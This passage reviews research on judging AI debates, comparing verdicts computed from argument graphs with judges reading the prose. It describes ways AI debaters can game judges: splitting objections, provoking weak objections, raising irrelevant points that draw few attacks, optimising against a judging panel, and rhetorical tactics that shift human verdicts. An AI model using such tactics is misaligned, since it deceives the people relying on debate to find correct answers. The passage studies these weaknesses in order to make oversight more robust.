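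Keeping one extractor secret might not help much either. When Zhou trained a model to satisfy the whole panel, a larger judge not used in the training went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. The judges assessed mathematics, so these figures don't predict how often extractors would agree on a false link. A direct test would compare the extractors' shared errors before and after debaters practised against one of them.

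The most direct way to deal with splitting is to limit the number of nodes. If B may post only three objections and uses them all on the price, B has none left for winter. Barnes and colleagues similarly restricted debaters to a few short claims, but they changed several other rules at the same time, so we can't tell from their experience what the limit achieved. A strict limit also encourages debaters to pack several points into one node. B might write "Electric buses are expensive and unreliable", and A's answer about fuel savings would then appear to defeat the point about reliability too. It would probably be better to limit the number of nodes but let either side ask for a split when a node contains two claims that need different answers.

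## Whether the verdict should be computed from the structure or read from the prose

Suppose A and B have settled their disputes over the record, and both accept a graph of the bus debate with five arguments and four attacks. They still need a verdict. A program could compute it from the graph's structure alone. A judge could instead read the speeches and use the graph as an index, for example to find what A said about cost. Or a formula could be used to determine which arguments survive, and a judge could weigh their content.

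Computing the verdict from the structure lets the losing side trace the result to a particular link, and it gives a fluent speaker no credit for fluency. But the links between claims can't settle whether an electric bus repays its price in six years. Someone reading the prose can question that claim, but may also be swayed by a confident tone.

### Turning links into strengths

Gradual semantics can show that A won narrowly, which grounded semantics can't. Any gradual method must specify how strong an argument is before anyone replies, how the replies combine, and how much they change that strength.

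The H-categorizer sets an argument's strength to 1 divided by 1 plus the total strength of its attackers. In the bus debate, A1 and A2 have no attackers and get 1. Each of B's objections has one attacker of strength 1, so it gets 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A0 has two attackers of strength 0.5, so it also gets 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. A's answers help A0 only by weakening B's objections. Grounded semantics accepts A0 and rejects B1, but the H-categorizer gives them the same strength.

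Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, add separate credit for defence. Their method starts with a language model, which reads two arguments at a time and scores from 0 to 1 how strongly the first undermines the second. That means 380 ordered pairs for 20 arguments and 1,560 for 40. A fixed formula then updates the strength of every argument:

```
              1 + β × (sum over k of D[k,j] × s[k])
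new s[j]  =  ───────────────────────────────────────
              1 + α × (sum over i of W[i,j] × s[i])
```

Here s[j] is the strength of argument j, and every argument starts at 1. W[i,j] is the model's score for i's attack on j. The denominator grows when j has more attackers, when their attacks score higher, or when the attackers are stronger. D[k,j] measures how far argument k defends j. An argument defends j by attacking one of j's attackers, so D[k,j] is the sum of W[k,i] × W[i,j] over every argument i. The settings α and β control how much attack and defence count, and the main experiments set them to 1 and 0.6. With β at 0, the formula reduces to the H-categorizer.

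The program repeats the update until the strengths stop changing. To help them settle, it moves each strength only 90% of the way to its new value in each round.

Suppose the model gives each of the four attacks in the bus debate a score of 1 and every other pair 0. B1 and B2 get 0.5 again. A0 now has two defenders as well as two weakened attackers, so it gets (1 + 0.6 × 2)/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.1. Changing the record gives these results:

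| Record | A0 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four attacks, as above | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No link from A2 to B2 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B adds that last winter was mild, which attacks A1 | 0.74 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| Objections and answers attack each other | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The mutual attacks are realistic because the scoring prompt contains the two arguments but not who spoke first. "Batteries fail in winter" contradicts the result of the winter trial about as much as the trial contradicts it, so a model may well give both directions a high score. A1 and A2 then also fall to 0.62, the same value as the objections they answer, so replying last gives no advantage.

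It is also odd that A0 can score 1.1 when an argument that nobody attacks scores only 1. With *n* fully answered objections, A0 scores (1 + 0.6*n*)/(1 + 0.5*n*), which rises with *n*, so under these settings A can gain by provoking weak objections and answering them. Misra and colleagues also tested GRASP on small artificial graphs, and one of their conditions was that unattacked arguments shouldn't rank below attacked ones. The bus debate breaks that condition, although GRASP broke only 0.3% of the conditions in those tests, compared with 7.1% when they switched off the defence term.

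They prove that the strengths always settle on a single answer if α and β are small enough. For the bus graph, this guarantee requires both to be at most 1/8. The experiments use far higher values, but the calculation for this graph still settles.

### Six models and 300 debates

To test the method, Misra and colleagues had five language models write 7,000 arguments on 50 motions, such as abolishing the minimum wage. Each of the 50 pooled debates had 40 arguments, which the models wrote independently of each other. Each of the 250 multi-turn debates had 20 arguments, with one model arguing both sides in turn.

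Six other models then acted as judges. Each ranked the arguments in a debate directly, from strongest to weakest, and separately scored every ordered pair of arguments for GRASP, a total of 173,000 pairs per model. The researchers compared the models' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Method | Tau, pooled | Tau, multi-turn |
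|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Direct ranking, with a definition of structural strength | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| GRASP | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Two models put about two-thirds of argument pairs in the same order when they ranked the arguments directly, and 81% with GRASP. Agreement improved less at the top of the rankings, where it might affect a close verdict. The average overlap between two models' top three arguments rose from 39% to 51% in pooled debates and from 41% to 49% in multi-turn ones.

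None of this shows that the rankings are right. A rule that sorted arguments by length would give every model the same ranking and a tau of 1. Models can also share mistakes, as Zhou's judges did when they accepted the same wrong answers.

Most of the gain seems to come from adding up many small judgements, and little from the treatment of defence. GRASP's rankings had a correlation of about −0.96 with the total attack on each argument, so the least attacked arguments tended to rank highest. One variant ranked arguments almost exactly from least to most attacked, and its tau was still about 0.6.

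A computed verdict may reward a debater for being beside the point, because an irrelevant argument can attract few attacks. On a motion to give young people's votes more weight, one of the 40 arguments was that secure blockchain voting could handle the different weights and prevent tampering. GRASP ranked this argument in the top three with every model's scores. When the same models ranked the arguments directly, they placed it between 17th and 39th. Misra and colleagues present this as a success, because GRASP made the models agree. But the argument hardly bears on whether young people should have more influence, which is probably why few others contradict it.

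The pair scores agree somewhat with human judgement. The researchers checked them on 12 pages from iDebate, a site that pairs each point with a written counterpoint. The models gave the paired counterpoint an average attack score of 0.76, compared with 0.38 for the other arguments on the page, but the counterpoint was the highest-scoring attacker for only 23% of points.

GRASP's scores did not predict which side people found convincing. On debate.org, where readers voted for the more convincing side, adding up each side's scores identified the winner in 49.3% of 5,717 debates, while always naming the side against the motion would have been right in about 59%. Misra and colleagues conclude that structural strength and persuasiveness are different things. The formula may indeed ignore persuasiveness, but the poor result may instead come from bad graphs, since the attack scores in this test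 came from RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model than the six judges.

### Selecting arguments and then reading them

Ruiz-Dolz, Heras and García-Fornes (2022), in *Automatic Debate Evaluation with Argumentation Semantics and Natural Language Argument Graph Networks*, use an argument graph to select arguments and a neural network to judge their text. They tested this on VivesDebate, which contains 29 Catalan debates from a university tournament, averaging 4,819 words each, and the jury's scores. Human annotators divided the debates into 7,810 units and drew all the links between them, so the results don't show how well the method would work with an automatically extracted graph.

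The program merges units that support or rephrase each other into a single argument and keeps the conflicts as attacks. It then finds sets of arguments that can be accepted together. Under naive semantics, no member of a set may attack another, and adding any other argument would introduce an attack between members. Preferred semantics also requires the set to counter every attack on its members.

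In the bus debate, preferred semantics gives the single set {A0, A1, A2}. Naive semantics gives that set and three others: {A1, B2}, {B1, A2} and {B1, B2}. The last set contains both of B's objections. Naive semantics allows it because the objections don't attack each other, even though A has answered both.

Each set becomes one example for the network. The program links every argument for the motion to every argument against it and converts their text into numbers that represent its meaning. The network then learns to predict which side won. The researchers trained on 23 debates, tested on six, and averaged three runs:

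| Method | F1, weighted by class |
|---|---|
| Naive semantics, then the network | 0.64 |
| Random guessing | 0.55 |
| Preferred semantics alone | 0.53 |
| Preferred semantics, then the network | 0.52 |
| Naive semantics alone | 0.48 |
| Text alone | 0.33 |
| Network on the full graph, without semantics | 0.33 |

(When they used semantics alone, the side with more accepted arguments won.)

Only one method beat random guessing, and with six test debates, a single verdict can change the score a lot. The text-only model was also a weak baseline, because it could process at most 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is less than an average debate, and it picked the side in favour as the winner every time. Current language models can process the whole transcript, so they would make a much fairer comparison.

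The successful combination used naive semantics, which ignores who answered whom. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues suggest that it did better partly because it produced 471 sets of arguments from the 29 debates, while preferred semantics produced only 32. The graph may therefore have helped mainly by turning a few long debates into many training examples. This is useful when data is scarce, but it's hardly evidence that working out which arguments survive leads to better verdicts.

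### Learning the formula from debates

A formula can also come after the reading. Pireaud, David and colleagues, in *Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates*, a 2026 conference paper, have language models rate each argument unit on ten attributes, such as clarity and emotional appeal, and each link on seven, such as certainty. A gradual semantics then combines the ratings in four steps:

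1. Merge the ratings of each unit or link into one strength.
2. Combine the strength of each link with that of the argument it comes from.
3. Weigh the support an argument receives against the attacks on it.
4. Raise or lower the argument's starting strength accordingly.

The researchers let training adjust the formulas for these steps. One option for the last step lowers a starting strength of *x* to *x* − *xy*/*w*, where *y* is the net attack and *w* is set by training. Suppose every argument in the bus debate starts at 0.5 and each attack is as strong as the argument making it. A0 then ends at 0.25 if *w* is 1 and at 0.31 if *w* is 2, because a larger *w* reduces the effect of attacks.

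The training data came from 600 short debates in which each of the two participants was either a person or GPT-4. Participants rated their agreement with the topic from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Mistral Large, a language model, drew the graphs. Its agreement with human experts on the links, measured by kappa, was 0.44, compared with 0.61 between two experts.

The system predicts a participant's final rating from the initial rating and the graph. The researchers then checked whether it had correctly predicted a move between disagreement, neutrality and agreement, and whether it had the direction of any change in the rating right. These are the best results on 90 test debates:

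| Method | Change of position | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no change | 61.1% | 46.7% |
| Language model reading the transcript | 64.4% | 47.8% |
| Graph neural network | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| Learned semantics | 72.2% | 50.0% |

The learned semantics was right about position in 65 of the 90 debates (72.2%), ten more than a program that always predicted no change. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). The researchers trained nearly 2,000 versions for each task and seem to have reported the one that did best on these debates, so luck probably raised its score. When they retrained it from ten random starting points, it averaged 65.0%. A fixed formula using only one attribute for arguments and one for links reached 71.1%, though this too was the best of many attempts.

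Even a reliable version would predict persuasion rather than judge debates, since a debater can win without changing their own mind, or become convinced of something false. The approach might transfer to verdicts if researchers trained the system on questions with known answers, and people could inspect the formula it learned. But a system trained to predict persuasion would presumably learn to score emotional appeals highly wherever they work.

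### What the order of speaking adds

Attack graphs leave out the order of speaking, but models seem to use it when they read a debate, as the shuffled debates in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* suggest.

In *Sequence Graph Network for Online Debate Analysis*, Mai, Gauch and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which side debate.org voters found more convincing. Their program treats each sentence as a node and links it to its neighbours in the same turn and to similar sentences in the speaker's previous turn and the opponent's last turn. It then processes the turns in order, so its representation of each turn draws on the earlier ones.

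| Method | Correct winner |
|---|---|
| Always name the more frequent winner | 52.5% |
| Graph alone | 54.1–56.5% |
| Models that read the debate in order, without the graph | 63.5–66.0% |
| Graph, one turn at a time | 67.5% |

On these figures, order matters more than the graph, but the graph still helps. Removing the links to the opponent's turn lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 56.2%, while removing either of the other two kinds of link lowered it by about five points. This gives some support for keeping the prose and the links together.

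The links are crude, however, because similar sentences don't necessarily contradict each other, as Mai and colleagues acknowledge. The graph alone may therefore have done poorly because of bad links, and a graph with accurate attacks might do better.

The way the researchers balanced the data is a bigger concern. The side against the motion had won 65% of the debates, so they added the last three rounds of longer debates that the side in favour had won. All the other excerpts came from the first three rounds, so any excerpt without an opening came from a debate that the side in favour won.

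A model that reads in order could learn to recognise the added excerpts by their missing opening. The published figures imply that about 400 of the roughly 2,450 items are added excerpts. A model that recognised them all, and otherwise always chose the side against, would be right about 71% of the time, more often than any model in the study. There is no direct evidence that the models did this, but it could explain part of the advantage of reading in order.

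### How rhetoric affects readers

People who read the prose also see everything a speaker does to sway them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, with three turns each. The judges had not read the story.

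The researchers made 64 altered versions of the four original debates. In each, one side used a rhetorical tactic: it kept returning to its opening account, used legal or technical jargon, relied on logical fallacies, or argued at greater length. The side using the tactic was right in half the versions and wrong in the other half. Each of 369 people then judged one debate.

The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only versions that moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so a typical attempt at manipulation might have less effect.

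Even without the tactics, judges did little better than guessing, which would give 50%. They named the right suspect about 51% of the time in the unaltered debates and 52% overall. Carro and colleagues' judges improved after a prose debate, so these stories may be unusually hard to settle. Still, keeping the prose and removing the rhetoric would not have made these judges accurate.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order never changed within a story, so the gap may reflect differences between the stories and have little to do with who spoke first. The true side spoke first in the two stories that judges found easiest. Among judges who explained their choice, 72% and 66% were right on those stories, compared with 51% and 29% on the other two.

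A computed verdict would probably resist some of these tactics. An attack graph doesn't record whose account came first, and an extractor that rewrites each unit plainly would remove much of the jargon. But the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, which could become an extra node. The graph would also still show a fallacious reply as an attack unless someone decided that it failed.

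An index might help by drawing readers' attention to the exchanges that matter. In a story about a stolen necklace, the decisive clue was the marks that pointed heels had left in the carpet. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time (29 of 34), compared with 25% (4 of 16) for the others, many of whom focused on the innocent suspect's large pockets. An index that placed the two points side by side would at least have made the heel marks harder to overlook. However, in the easiest story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

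Judges who cited a contradiction chose the side with the tactic in two of eight cases (25%), compared with 63% for other judges. But they had all read the easiest story, so this is at most a hint that checking how claims fit together protects a reader.

### Truth, agreement or the jury's choice

These studies all report scores for judging or predicting debates, but they compare their results with different things:

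| Study | Compared with | Source of the links |
|---|---|---|
| Misra and colleagues | Other models' rankings, and in one test readers' votes | Models scoring every pair |
| Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues | The jury's choice | Human annotators |
| Pireaud and colleagues | Debaters' own changes of mind | A language model |
| Mai and colleagues | Readers' votes | Similarity between sentences |
| Liu and colleagues | The known culprit | No graph |

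Only Liu and colleagues measured whether verdicts were correct, and their judges had no graph. A jury's choice is a reasonable target for a program that helps run tournaments, but a poor one for supervising AI systems, where the debate is meant to find the right answer and a jury can prefer the better speaker.

### An experiment on questions with known answers

A direct comparison would apply every method to the same debates, on questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges can't look up. Liu and colleagues have released their 68 dialogues, which would be enough for a pilot. But the dialogues cover only four stories, too few for a proper test, since one unusually hard story could decide the result.

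For each question, the researchers would produce two debates, one with the true side speaking first and one with it speaking second. Half the questions would include a rhetorical tactic, on the true side as often as on the false one. Annotators would draw a graph of each debate without knowing the answer, and a program would draw another. The debates would then go through five arrangements:

| Arrangement | How it reaches the verdict |
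|---|---|
| Prose only | A judge reads the transcript |
| Graph only | A formula computes the verdict from the links |
| Prose with an index | A judge reads the transcript and can jump from each argument to its recorded replies |
| Combined | Judges rate each argument from its passage, and a formula combines the ratings |
| Prose with a plain list | A judge reads the transcript with a list of its arguments but no links |

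The plain list is a control, because any extra material may make people read more slowly and carefully. An index's benefit should be attributed to its links only if the index works better than the list.

The researchers would have to choose the formula and a rule for ties in advance. When two suspects can't both be guilty, each accusation attacks the other, so grounded semantics may accept neither and leave a tie. Counting a tie as half a correct answer would be fair to both sides.

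An experiment would need about 390 independent verdicts per arrangement, more than Liu and colleagues collected in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%. Because a formula gives only one verdict per graph, the experiment would need hundreds of questions, and recruiting more judges for the same few would not be enough.

Testing the formula on both sets of graphs would help explain a failure. If it did well on the annotators' graphs but badly on the program's, the problem would be extraction. If it did badly on both, a better extractor would probably not help much.

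Finished transcripts can't show how debaters would adapt to a particular method of judging. A second round should therefore let AI debaters practise against each arrangement before the researchers measure its accuracy again. A formula that works on ordinary debates might do much worse once debaters learn to split their objections or make points that nobody bothers to attack.
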